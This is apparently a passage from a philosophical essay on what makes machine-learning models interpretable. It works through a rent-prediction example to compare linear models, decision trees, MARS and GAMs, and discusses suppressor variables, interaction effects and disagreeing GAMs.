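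On this approach, an explanation of the same model to the same person can also be right for one further goal and wrong for another. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. That may be a good basis for contesting the decision but a poor guide to getting a loan next year, because it describes only the model, not how a change in income would affect the applicant's other circumstances.

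Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that there is no single kind of intelligibility, only different types for different individuals and uses, and that designers should proceed differently depending on who the system must be intelligible to. The relational form accommodates this variety without requiring a new concept for each audience, since one concept can take the agent and the task as parameters.

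Explaining a model to several audiences is harder when the model is complex. Räz considers giving laypeople a sketch of the expert's explanation. The sketch may mislead them if they don't learn what it leaves out, but learning that may cause the overload it was meant to prevent. He suggests having an expert guide them through the difference, which is expensive. The problem hardly arises for a model with two inputs and three numbers, because the tenant can have the same formula as the statistician.

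*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the usual picture, in which methods deliver explanations to specific stakeholders in particular contexts, "crucially incomplete". It argues that researchers should also coordinate their efforts to discover how trained systems are organised. This is a fair point about research priorities, but the definition still includes an agent. Here the agent is a research community, which has more time, instruments and questions than any tenant.

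### Does this make interpretability subjective?

Interpretability can depend on who is using the model without being a matter of opinion, just as chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people because of their biochemistry. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" and "transparency" sometimes for properties of AI systems and sometimes for the epistemic situation of humans. The relational form involves both.

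It matters which feature of the agent the verdict depends on. In the rent table, it depends on the tenant's abilities, which include substituting numbers but not rearranging equations. Other people can check these abilities by giving the tenant the formula, a pencil and five minutes. A tenant's feeling of understanding may not match them. One tenant may say that the formula makes sense and then claim that moving from 3 km to 8 km lowers the rent by 20, when the answer is 100, while another may feel lost and get every answer right. Beisbart and Räz point out that a definition based on abilities can leave out the feeling. They grant that people care about different aspects of interpretability, but hold that whether a given aspect has been properly addressed is an objective matter.

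A more radical dependence on context would be damaging, because it would let the questioner's mood determine what counts as a good answer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that explanations answer why-questions whose meaning depends on context. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, on this theory, context could also determine, more or less freely, which facts count as an answer. Räz accepts that context determines what someone is asking but denies that it determines what counts as a good answer.

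His example is a person who asks which similar inputs would have changed a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the city subsidises flats whose predicted rent is below 1,000, and refuses a 65-square-metre flat 3 km out because the linear model predicts 1,020. The applicant asks which similar flats would have qualified. "Similar" is vague, since nobody has said how many square metres count as much as a kilometre. But any adequate answer has to use the boundary where the predicted rent is 1,000, and an explanation without it doesn't answer the question even if it satisfies the applicant. A 63-square-metre flat at the same distance would have qualified, and so would a 65-square-metre flat more than 4 km out.

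Räz doesn't claim complete objectivity. He says that whether people can grasp a scientific explanation is a matter of consensus in the scientific community, and communities can disagree or be wrong. A test of stated abilities depends less on consensus, because a community that agrees it can follow a model may still fail the test.

One can also abuse the relational form by choosing the agent after seeing the model. A deep network is interpretable to a being with perfect memory and a thousand years to study it. If A is defined as "someone who can find the errors in this model", every model is interpretable to A for finding errors. To prevent this, one has to describe the agent's abilities and resources without mentioning the model, and keep the agent and the task fixed when comparing models. Two fixed agents might still rank the rent tree and the rent formula in opposite orders. Each ranking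 would be a fact about that agent, and there need not be a fact about which model is more interpretable overall.

Fixing the agent also helps to reconcile two descriptions of interpretability in a recent review. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call interpretability a user-defined concept and describe it in terms of a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model. They also say that it is primarily a feature of the model's form. On their view, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. Both descriptions can be true for a fixed user and task. Changing the rent formula's 12 to a 13 doesn't affect what the tenant can do with it, but adding 398 inputs affects it a lot. Gambhir and colleagues allow exceptions for special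 values such as zero. If the weight on distance were zero, for example, the tenant could ignore distance.

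## Are linear models and decision trees interpretable for the same reason?

In *ML interpretability*, Räz examines models that people already call interpretable and asks what makes them so. Most philosophers who write about interpretability start instead with neural networks and ask what people fail to understand about them. Räz argues that linear models and small trees share no property that explains why people can understand them. Such a property would be a good candidate for a definition. He thinks interpretability has no single explication, although one can say clearly what it amounts to for each kind of model.

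Räz makes the question as narrow as he can by considering only functional interpretability, or how well people understand the predictor function as a whole. For the rent formula, this means knowing how it predicts rents in general, not just why it predicts 1,200 for one flat. He sets aside whether the function is right about the world and how training produced it. He considers a model's inner workings only where they help people understand the function, and he assumes that inputs and outputs are continuous quantities, such as square metres and euros. Gambhir and colleagues likewise define interpretability without reference to data or domain knowledge.

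Because we are setting training aside, we can also set aside the common complaint that a small change in the data can produce a tree with very different splits. This matters to someone who wants to learn about the housing market from the tree, but not to a tenant who only wants to understand the tree the agency uses now.

Räz gives two reasons why even this narrow kind of understanding matters. Nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does without first knowing how it behaves, and people can't challenge a prediction that affects them unless they know what it is. The second reason supports less than he needs, since a tenant can dispute a rent of 1,200 while knowing only that one output. The tenant would need to know more of the function only to make a broader complaint, such as that the formula overcharges for large flats.

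### What people grasp in each model

Räz lists four properties that help people grasp a linear model. In the rent formula they look like this:

- The function has a simple shape. If one plots the rent above a grid of areas and distances, the result is a flat, tilted plane.
- The parameters have a direct meaning. The 12 and the −20 are the amounts by which the output changes per square metre and per kilometre. A single weight in a neural network has no such simple relation to the output.
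- The function is additive. An area of 80 square metres contributes 960, whatever the distance.
- The same change of input has the same effect everywhere. One more kilometre lowers the rent by 20 for every flat.

Only linear models have the last property, because no other function has the same slope everywhere. This property also implies additivity, and Räz acknowledges that his list may contain overlaps and gaps. He also doesn't treat every item as necessary. Nobody can draw the plane for a model with five inputs, but he finds it implausible to call such a model completely uninterpretable for that reason.

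For trees he lists three properties:

- The function is constant over simple regions. The rent tree looks like three terraces, at heights of 800, 1,000 and 1,250. One can also draw it as a branching diagram, which still works when there are too many inputs to plot the terraces.
- Each region has a short description, such as "over 50 square metres and within 5 km".
- The model reaches each output through a few yes-or-no questions.

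The descriptions are short because the algorithm splits one region at a time. Räz follows a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, whose chapter *Additive Models, Trees, and Related Methods* explains this point. Dividing up the inputs with arbitrary horizontal and vertical lines can create regions that are hard to describe, even though each line is easy to describe. Splitting one region at a time avoids this, because the answers on the way to a leaf together describe its region. The chapter also notes that trees are popular in medicine, perhaps because they resemble the way doctors think.

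Räz admits that the third property concerns how the model processes an input, whereas functional interpretability concerns the resulting function. An earlier draft included a fourth property, that trees automatically select the inputs that matter most. The published version leaves it out, which makes sense because the selection happens in training.

### Two paradigms

The difference is easiest to see by querying the two models. Suppose a tenant knows that a model is linear in area and distance but doesn't know its weights or intercept. They ask for the rent of a flat of 80 square metres at 3 km and get 1,200. Adding one square metre gives 1,212, and adding one kilometre instead gives 1,180. The weights must therefore be 12 and −20 and the intercept 300, so three queries around a single flat are enough to determine the model's output everywhere.

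If the tenant runs the same three queries on the rent tree, each returns 1,250. The tenant can't use these answers to work out what the tree predicts for small or distant flats. To understand the tree, the tenant has to start with the whole partition and then look up the value in each region.

Räz concludes that interpretability has two paradigms. In the linear paradigm, people grasp the function through the form of its formula and can infer its global behaviour from its local behaviour. In the tree paradigm, people grasp the function through how it partitions the inputs, which the branching diagram represents. Molnar and colleagues similarly say that a linear model is always a weighted sum, so people interpret the weights, whereas a tree's structure comes from the data, so people interpret the structure.

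The inference from local to global works only for a person who already knows that the model is linear. Someone who didn't know the tree's form might conclude from three answers of 1,250 that every flat costs 1,250. A person therefore has to know the form first. Räz does emphasise form, and says that philosophers writing about grasping discuss manipulating and visualising a representation at length but say little about recognising its form. Recognising the form is a reason why people can pass the tests of grasping, though, rather than a further test. People show that they recognise the linear form by foreseeing, for example, that another kilometre will cost every tenant the same.

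Räz also claims, too strongly, that linear models are intrinsically protected against overfitting and trees are not. A model overfits when it matches accidents in the training data that don't recur in new data. A linear model with 400 inputs can normally match the rents of 401 flats exactly, whatever those rents are. With two inputs, though, a linear model stays a single plane however much data there is, while a tree can keep adding leaves. This difference between the two classes of model doesn't make a particular tree with three leaves any harder to understand.

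Other researchers draw a similar distinction between the classes. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) groups linear models and GAMs together because both assign each input a contribution to the output. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that certain questions about an ensemble of small trees are computationally feasible to answer if it has only a few trees, but infeasible for an ensemble of even two linear models.

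### The search for a shared property

A definition could still cover both paradigms if the functions themselves shared a mathematical property. Räz considers four candidates and rejects each because small trees can lack it.

The rent tree is not linear, because the effect of distance depends on area. It is not continuous either, because its output jumps from 800 to 1,250 when a flat near the centre passes 50 square metres, and it is not smooth, because a function has no slope at a jump. It is monotonic, since it never lowers the rent for a larger flat or raises it for a more distant one, but a tree that is just as small and easy to understand need not be. For example, a tree could give 900 within 1 km of the centre, where noise from bars lowers rents, 1,100 between 1 and 5 km, and 850 further out, so that its output rises and then falls with distance.

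These properties aren't sufficient either. A linear function of 400 inputs is linear, continuous, smooth and monotone, yet nobody would call it highly interpretable.

The only functions that both linear models and decision trees can represent are constant ones, such as "every flat costs 950". A tree's output doesn't change within a region, so its slope there is zero. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so if its slope is zero in one region, it is zero everywhere and only the intercept remains.

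The proof depends on Räz's assumption that inputs are continuous. Suppose the only input is whether a flat has a balcony, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The linear model 900 + 100·balcony and the tree "if there is a balcony, 1,000; otherwise 900" are then the same function. Räz names discrete inputs as a topic for further work, and many real datasets contain them.

Ruling out four candidates also doesn't show that there is no fifth. Both rent models, for example, are linear on each of a few rectangular regions. The formula has one such region, and the tree has three, each with weights of zero. This property also covers trees that have a separate linear formula in every leaf. Friedman (1990) reports in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* that researchers had proposed such trees but seldom used them. He suspects this is because they don't drop inputs that are irrelevant in a region,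 which limits both their power and interpretability. The property also excludes a GAM with smoothly bending curves. It is therefore not a very good definition of interpretability, but it is a mathematical property the two clear cases share.

Another possible shared reason is that the parts of these models don't mix inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that each contribution in a basic GAM involves a single input, and that each split in a tree compares a single input with a threshold. The textbook chapter *Additive Models, Trees, and Related Methods* gives this idea some support. It warns that splitting on a weighted sum, such as whether 12·area − 20·distance is below 700, can make a tree more accurate but less interpretable. However, models that add up hundreds of trees use the same kind of single-input split, and people consider them less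 interpretable than one tree. A definition based on this idea would have to limit the number of parts as well as their kind.

### Reading one function in both ways

The two paradigms look less separate once one rewrites the rent tree as a sum:

rent = 800 + 200·I(area > 50) + 250·I(area > 50 and distance ≤ 5)

Every flat starts at 800. A flat of more than 50 square metres costs 200 more, and another 250 if it is also within 5 km of the centre. This is the same function as the tree, but here people can understand it as a formula. Conversely, one can draw a linear model with yes-or-no inputs as a tree.

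Translation can be expensive, though. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as a balcony, a lift and a cellar, each add their own amount to the rent. The formula needs 11 numbers. The tree needs 1,024 leaves, one for every combination. With continuous inputs, a tree can only approximate a linear model by a staircase. For flats of 20 to 120 square metres that are up to 20 km out, a tree that stays within 50 euros of the rent formula needs at least 192 leaves. (Each leaf has a single output, so the formula can't vary by more than 100 inside it. The largest rectangle that satisfies this covers about 4.2 square metres by 2.5 km.)

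Someone given that tree would have trouble seeing that it approximates a single tilted plane. Friedman criticizes trees in general because people can't tell from a tree whether it approximates a simple function, such as a linear or additive one, or a function with complicated interactions.

These examples support Räz's view that people understand linear models and decision trees in different ways, but the difference lies more in the representations than in the functions. Räz says something close to this when he writes that people grasp linear models through a representation of the function and trees through a representation of the partition. The rent formula and the rent tree are clear cases because each has at least one short representation that people know how to read.

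### MARS and the price of a knot

Räz next looks for a model that unifies the paradigms. He chooses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which Friedman developed by modifying the algorithm for growing trees.

MARS builds its function out of hinges. The hinge (x − t)₊ equals x − t if x is greater than t, and 0 otherwise. Its mirror image, (t − x)₊, is positive when x is less than t, and 0 otherwise. The point t where a hinge bends is called a knot. For example, (area − 50)₊ is 0 for a flat of 45 square metres and 30 for a flat of 80.

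The algorithm starts with a constant. At each step, it multiplies every term already in the sum by every mirrored pair of hinges, and adds the pair of products that most reduces the error. It tries knots at every value in the data, so with 100 flats and two inputs there can be 400 hinges. Multiplying the constant by a hinge gives a term in one input, and multiplying an area hinge by a distance hinge gives an interaction. When the sum reaches a preset length, the algorithm deletes terms one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal increases the error least.

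For the flats, the result might be

rent = 900 + 10·(area − 50)₊ − 0.5·(area − 50)₊·(distance − 5)₊ − 15·(50 − area)₊ − 8·(distance − 10)₊ − 6·(area − 90)₊

The 80-square-metre flat gets 1,200 at 3 km and 1,155 at 8 km. But in this order the formula isn't very informative. Friedman's remedy is to regroup the terms by the inputs they contain:

- area alone: 10·(area − 50)₊ − 15·(50 − area)₊ − 6·(area − 90)₊
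- distance alone: −8·(distance − 10)₊
- area and distance together: −0.5·(area − 50)₊·(distance − 5)₊

One can now plot the area group as a curve. It rises by 15 euros per square metre up to 50 square metres, by 10 from there to 90, and by 4 after that. For small flats, distance makes no difference until 10 km. For larger flats, it starts to matter at 5 km, and the effect of each kilometre grows with the size of the flat. One can plot the two-input group as a surface. Groups with three or more inputs are harder to show, so users who care about interpretability often limit each term to two inputs. Limiting each term to one input makes the model additive.

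According to *Additive Models, Trees, and Related Methods*, MARS becomes the ordinary tree-growing algorithm if it replaces each hinge with a step from 0 to 1 and discards a term after multiplying it by another. Discarding terms makes it hard for trees to represent additive functions, because every split replaces a simpler term with two more specific ones.

Räz nevertheless calls MARS only a weak unification, because he thinks the two paradigms reappear when the algorithm decides how many terms to keep. It chooses the version of the model with the lowest value of

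GCV = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (1 − M/N)², with M = r + c·K

GCV stands for generalized cross-validation. The numerator is the squared error on the N training examples, and M is a penalty for complexity. In the textbook's version, r is the number of terms (not counting any that are combinations of others), K is the number of knots, and c is the number of terms each knot counts as, usually 3.

One possible model of the rents, P, has a constant, a pair of area hinges at 50, a pair of distance hinges at 5, and the two products of (area − 50)₊ with a pair of distance hinges at 8. It has seven terms and three knots. Another possible model, Q, has a constant, (area − 40)₊, (distance − 5)₊ and the product (area − 70)₊·(distance − 10)₊. It has four terms and four knots.

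| Price of a knot | Penalty for P (r = 7, K = 3) | Penalty for Q (r = 4, K = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 13 | 12 |
| c = 3 | 16 | 16 |
| c = 4 | 19 | 20 |

At the usual penalty rate, P and Q count as equally complex. With 100 flats, a penalty of 16 raises the squared error of each by about 42%, so the one that fits better is preferred. If they fit equally well, a slightly lower rate favours Q and a slightly higher one favours P.

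Räz describes M as literally a sum of two kinds of simplicity. He associates having few variables with the linear paradigm and having few splits with trees. He says that no particular balance between them has a theoretical justification, so the choice is pragmatic.

Both claims need qualifying. In his original paper, Friedman adds the extra penalty for each term other than the constant, rather than for each knot. As long as no term is a combination of others, the total penalty depends only on the number of terms. Model Q is then simpler than model P whatever the size of the extra penalty, and the formula includes only one kind of simplicity. Users of Friedman's version still choose between kinds of simplicity when they decide how many inputs a term may contain. A low limit keeps each term easy to plot but may require more terms for the same accuracy.

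Friedman also cites a theoretical argument for a penalty of 2 per knot in additive models, based on how much an extra knot reduces the error on average. In his simulations the best value was always between 2 and 4, and the choice within that range hardly affected accuracy. But these values are meant to improve prediction. A knot gets a larger penalty than an ordinary term because the algorithm searches through many positions for it and can easily fit noise, which has nothing to do with how much harder the knot makes the model to understand. If one applies the textbook's count to the original rent models, the formula scores 3 for its three terms, and the tree scores 3 + 3·2 = 9 for its three leaves and two thresholds. This doesn't show that the tree is three times as hard to understand. Räz is therefore right that the statistics don't determine how to weigh the two kinds of simplicity for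 a human reader, and the data won't settle it either, since accuracy hardly depends on the penalty.

### How GAMs differ

GAMs extend linear models in another way, by keeping additivity without requiring each feature's effect to be a straight line. In a GAM of the rents, moving from 3 km to 8 km lowers the rent by the same amount for every flat, but an extra square metre may add more to a flat of 30 square metres than to one of 90. A person can therefore only partly infer the model's global behaviour from its behaviour on one flat.

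Räz finds that people grasp GAMs and MARS models in the same two steps. They first use the form of the function to separate it into parts, and then examine the parts, for example by plotting them. A GAM makes the first step easy because it separates completely into functions of single inputs, though these curves can have almost any shape. The second step is easy for a MARS model, which may contain interactions but is built from straight segments and simple products. MARS also selects inputs, so an input's absence from the final model is informative, while the standard procedure for GAMs fits a curve for every input, even those that contribute little.

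The textbook chapter compares how well several of these models detect spam in a set of 4,601 emails, using 57 inputs that mostly record how often certain words and characters occur. This is classification, which Räz doesn't cover, but the models have the same forms. The GAM misclassified 5.3% of test emails, a MARS model with interactions of at most two inputs 5.5%, a linear model 7.6% and a tree with 17 leaves 9.3%. The MARS model's interactions therefore brought no improvement over the GAM.

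People can also read different things off the two models. One curve in the GAM shows that the probability of spam drops sharply when "george", the first name of the researcher who donated the data, appears once, and hardly changes with further repetitions. The tree contains a conditional rule that many dollar signs suggest spam unless "hp", the name of the researcher's employer, is also frequent.

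One form of model isn't always more accurate than another. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a dataset on which a GAM without interactions was almost exactly as accurate as decision trees that relied only on interactions. In such cases, developers can choose the form their users find easier to understand.

### Heterogeneous, but like proof?

Räz concludes from his four cases that interpretability is heterogeneous, even in the narrow functional sense. But he rejects Lipton's view that it is ill-defined, because for each kind of model one can say clearly what people understand and how.

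Räz supports this with an analogy to mathematical proof. No single method proves every proposition, so mathematicians use different ones, such as induction or contradiction. Yet it is comparatively easy to check whether a given proof is acceptable, and the criteria are clear. Räz thinks interpretability is similar. People need different tools for different models, and for many models they don't have any yet, but the tools for GAMs and MARS are clear and understandable.

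The analogy with proof is a good reply to those who infer that a concept is confused because it covers varied cases, since nobody thinks the concept of proof is ill-defined because there are many methods of proof. But the analogy also works against Räz. Logicians have a general definition of proof, as a series of statements each of which is an assumption or follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Proofs by induction and by contradiction both meet this standard, and differ in how people find them. If interpretability were like this, a linear model and a tree would both meet a single standard, and Räz's cases would show only that they meet it in different ways.

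Some of Räz's own wording suggests this reading. He writes of heterogeneity in the means by which people achieve interpretability, and different means don't imply different concepts. You can find out how far a flat is from the centre with a map or by cycling there, and both methods measure distance. Likewise, a person may read a formula for a linear model and a branching diagram for a decision tree, and in both cases be able to say what would happen to the rent if the flat were larger. Räz first explicates interpretability as the degree to which people grasp the function, and his comparison of the two paradigms doesn't show that grasping it is a different achievement in each.

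He separately argues for a deeper kind of heterogeneity, in which models vary along several dimensions, including size and interactions, and trade-offs between these make it hard to assign any model a single degree of interpretability. This argument depends on whether one can combine the dimensions into one measure.

### Does clarity in each case add up to an explication?

By Carnap's requirements, Räz's account does well on similarity, since he builds it from cases that almost everyone accepts. It is exact about additivity and constant slope, which have mathematical definitions, but "simple description" and "easy to grasp" are about as vague as "interpretable". He also doesn't specify the agent. He writes about what "we" can grasp, and evidently has in mind readers who are comfortable with algebra and plots. A tenant who can't read equations would get much less from the linear form than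 he describes.

One defence of the piecemeal approach is that an explication may have a limited scope. Mohs's scratch test covers only minerals, but it is still a good explication of hardness. Similarly, one could say that when two linear models draw on the same clearly labelled inputs, the one that uses only some of the other's inputs is more interpretable, and that a pruned tree is more interpretable than the original. Each rule is exact enough to use and agrees with the clear cases. Together they are a set of partial explications, which Carnap's method allows.

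Fruitfulness is the weak point. A biologist who explained "fish" by describing salmon, trout and cod in detail would have said something clear about each of them, but couldn't use those descriptions to decide about whales. Räz's account has the same problem with models outside his four classes. Consider the formula

rent = 15 · area · 0.95^distance

This model isn't additive, because each kilometre lowers the price of a large flat by more than that of a small one, and it doesn't partition the inputs into regions. Yet it is easy to understand. A flat in the centre costs 15 euros per square metre, and each kilometre takes 5% off. Taking logarithms would make the model linear by turning the product into a sum, and Räz mentions that GAMs may include a transformation of this kind. But many functions become additive after some transformation, including ones that nobody finds easy to follow. To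 decide which transformations preserve interpretability, one needs to know how additivity helps people understand a model, and a list of the properties of linear models doesn't include that.

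## Does grasping the formula tell us what the weights mean?

Someone who grasps the rent formula knows that the model adds 12 euros to the predicted rent for every extra square metre. The formula doesn't establish that an extra square metre raises actual rents in the city by 12 euros, and that claim can be false even when the model predicts rents accurately.

In Räz's terms, knowing what the formula does is understanding *of* a model, while using it to learn about the city is understanding *with* a model. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding of a model people need to understand anything with it. According to Räz, Emily Sullivan thinks people already understand machine-learning models well enough to learn about the world with them, a view he and Beisbart have challenged. Simple models make a good test case because people can understand them almost completely and still draw the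 wrong conclusions about the world.

### A weight on an uninformative input

Suppose tenants pay their landlord one monthly total, which covers the base rent and a charge for heating. A researcher wants to estimate the base rent z from the total x₁ and the heating charge x₂. If e is the cost of heating, then

x₁ = z + e and x₂ = e

Suppose also that heating costs depend on the age of the boiler and are independent of the base rent. The best linear model is then x₁ − x₂, which gives the base rent exactly. No other weights do this, because a model with weights a and b computes a·z + (a + b)·e, which equals z for every flat only if a = 1 and b = −1.

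Here are four flats, which we can take to be equally common:

| Base rent (z) | Heating (x₂) | Total (x₁) | Model's output (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 |

The heating charge alone doesn't help predict the base rent, which averages 1,100 whether heating is cheap or expensive. Yet its weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as the weight on the total. A reader might wrongly infer that landlords lower the base rent when heating is expensive. Heating gets a weight only because subtracting it removes an irrelevant part of the total. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

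A reader who makes this mistake may still understand the model perfectly. They can predict its behaviour without calculating and work out its output for any pair of numbers, so they pass both tests of grasping. The weight even matches a fact about the flats. Among flats with the same total, each extra euro of heating goes with one euro less of base rent, as the two flats with a total of 1,300 show. The reader's mistake is to ignore the condition that the total stays the same.

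What-if questions need similar care. If a clerk types in a heating charge that is 50 euros too high, the output falls by 50. If heating actually becomes 50 euros more expensive, the total also rises by 50, so the output stays the same. The formula is enough to answer the question about the typing error, but answering the one about heating costs also requires knowing that the total includes them.

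### Surgeons and brain–computer interfaces

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain research. Researchers train linear models to infer from brain recordings what a person is doing or imagining, and then often take large weights to mark where the relevant activity occurs. In one example, one channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best model subtracts the second from the first, as in the heating example.

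The misleading weight can also be the larger one. In another of their examples, the first channel correlates at 0.83 with the condition the model has to detect, and the second at 0.04. The best linear combination of the two correlates at 0.92 and weights the second channel twice as heavily as the first. This is no problem for a brain–computer interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which only has to read the signal accurately. But a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

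Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a model with a single output ŷ, the entry for input xᵢ is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The pattern is the average change in each input that goes with a one-unit increase in the output. In the heating example, it is 1 for the total and 0 for heating, so it correctly shows which input carries information about the base rent. But nobody could calculate a base rent from it, because it leaves out the subtraction. Even for the same model and reader, the weights are better for predicting and the pattern is better for finding which inputs carry information. The pattern also depends on how the inputs vary together in the data, and the formula doesn't contain that information.

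Additive models have the same problem. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that a GAM can give a suppressor a curve that is far from flat, and extend activation patterns to GAMs. In slides on this work, Clark and colleagues (2026) sort the inputs of a model that predicts hospital deaths. Some inputs affect the model's output but are uninformative about mortality on their own. Others are somewhat informative on their own, but the model uses them in the opposite direction. Still others predict mortality on their own, but the model doesn't use them when it has the other inputs. People who look only at the GAM's curves can't tell these cases apart.

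### The demand for a formal standard

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that suppressors refute the widespread view that linear models are easy to interpret. This is right if interpreting a model means learning about the world from its weights, but it doesn't show that x₁ − x₂ is hard to understand.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that people who call linear models and GAMs interpretable rarely say which interpretations they have in mind. Likewise, they say, researchers often define a method for explaining neural networks only by its algorithm, without saying what would make its results correct. They want researchers to find out what particular users need to know and state this as a formal problem before designing a method. Researchers would then analyse the method mathematically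 and test it on artificial data with known right answers.

Their main example of a formal requirement is the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives non-zero importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the target. Treating the size of a weight as the input's importance violates this requirement in the heating example. Haufe and colleagues report that many popular explanation methods violate it too.

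This matters for audits. Suppose a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex. The model may favour one sex, or it may use the weight to remove an irrelevant difference between the sexes from another input. In the second case, deleting sex as an input can make the model worse by letting that difference affect its output. If the researcher in the heating example drops the heating charge, the best linear model becomes 450 + ½·total. Two flats with the same base rent of 1,000 now get estimates of 1,000 and 1,100 because one has more expensive heating, whereas the original model gave them the same estimate.

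Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for the purposes they discuss, but it is too strict for inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither input is associated with the target on its own, so the property would deny importance to both, although together they determine the target completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one input at a time is not enough. (Their own example uses inputs of 0 and 1, for which each input does carry some information by itself.)

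They conclude that one needs causal knowledge. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a test for diabetes, and

blood glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

In a model that predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrate intake, a large breakfast lowers the predicted risk because it accounts for some of the high glucose. The standard version of Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, therefore makes a large breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe change the method to treat the other inputs as set by intervention rather than observed, and carbohydrates then get no importance. But this method requires knowing what causes what, which in general can't be determined from the formula or the data.

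### One function, several sets of effects

The difficulty so far has been relating a clear formula to the world. When a function contains an interaction, an input's effect can be unclear even within the model.

Suppose a flat costs 900 euros, plus 100 if it has a balcony and also faces south. Let x₁ be 1 for a balcony and x₂ be 1 for a flat that faces south, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then

rent = 900 + 100·x₁·x₂

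It looks as if a balcony has no effect of its own. But the product can be rewritten as

x₁·x₂ = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼

so the same function is also

rent = 875 + 50·x₁ + 50·x₂ + 100·(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

Now a balcony seems to add 50. One can also write

rent = 900 + 100·x₁ + 100·x₂ − 100·(x₁ or x₂)

where the last bracket is 1 if the flat has at least one of the two features. Here a balcony seems to add 100. All three formulas give 1,000 for a flat with both features and 900 for any other.

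*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) says that such formulas lead to contradictory interpretations of one function. The contradiction disappears once "effect" is defined. A balcony adds 0 to a flat that doesn't face south, 100 to one that does, and 50 on average. But a reader who sees only the number next to x₁ can't tell which of these effects it is.

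Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) uses the convention of attributing to single inputs everything they can account for and counting only the remainder as interaction. To do this, it requires every single-input effect to average to zero, and every interaction to average to zero over each of its inputs.

For models built from trees, Lengerich and colleagues do this by moving averages between tables. In the balcony example, the interaction starts as a two-by-two table with 100 in one cell and 0 in the others. The row for flats with a balcony averages 50, so the algorithm subtracts 50 from both cells in that row and adds it to the balcony's own effect. It does the same for the columns, then moves the average of each single effect into the intercept. The intercept becomes 925, the average rent. Having a balcony adds 25 and not having one subtracts 25, and the same goes for facing south. The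 interaction adds 25 if the flat has both features or neither, and subtracts 25 if it has only one.

These numbers assume that the four kinds of flat are equally common. If 90% of flats face south, whether or not they have a balcony, a balcony makes an average difference of 90 euros instead of 50. If only 10% do, the difference is 10 euros. The function is the same in all these cases. Lengerich and colleagues therefore insist that people specify a distribution of the data before they interpret the effects. They prefer the true distribution, but acknowledge that people seldom know it. When they trained models on data about the COMPAS risk tool, the strength of the effects varied considerably with the distribution they chose.

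A convention can still remove confusion. In a model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude originally put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The separate influences of Los Angeles and San Francisco caused this effect, which disappeared once the algorithm moved the averages.

The division into effects matters for Räz's account because he thinks people grasp GAMs and MARS models by separating them into parts. In a purely additive function, the parts are unique except for constants. If f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) equals g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) for every combination of inputs, then f₁ − g₁ equals g₂ − f₂. One side depends only on x₁ and the other only on x₂, so both must be constant. With interactions, the parts are no longer guaranteed to be unique. The question "What does a balcony do in this model?" then has no single answer until someone chooses a convention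 for dividing the function into effects. Functional ANOVA provides one, but its answer depends on data outside the model, even though the question is about the model.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even purely additive models can leave the reader unsure about the world, because different algorithms can fit different functions to the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting generalized additive models (GAMs) on ten datasets. The four leading algorithms differed in accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on average, measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

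Their curves differed much more. On the COMPAS data, one GAM showed no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong one. The GAMs also differed on whether the risk increased with the length of a defendant's stay. A person could understand each of these models completely and still not know which one to believe. A flat curve for race doesn't rule out a racial pattern either. Chang and colleagues point out that an algorithm that favours a few strong inputs can hide such a pattern in other inputs that correlate with race.

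Some curves did reveal something about the data. In records from intensive care, the curves from two of the algorithms showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at 332 on a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen. The drop appeared because hospitals often hadn't taken this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. An algorithm that fits smooth curves did not show the drop.

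But sharp jumps can also come from the algorithm. Tree-based GAMs showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. The researchers then replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, and the tree-based GAMs still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The medical explanation may be correct, but the dips in the original risk curve are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

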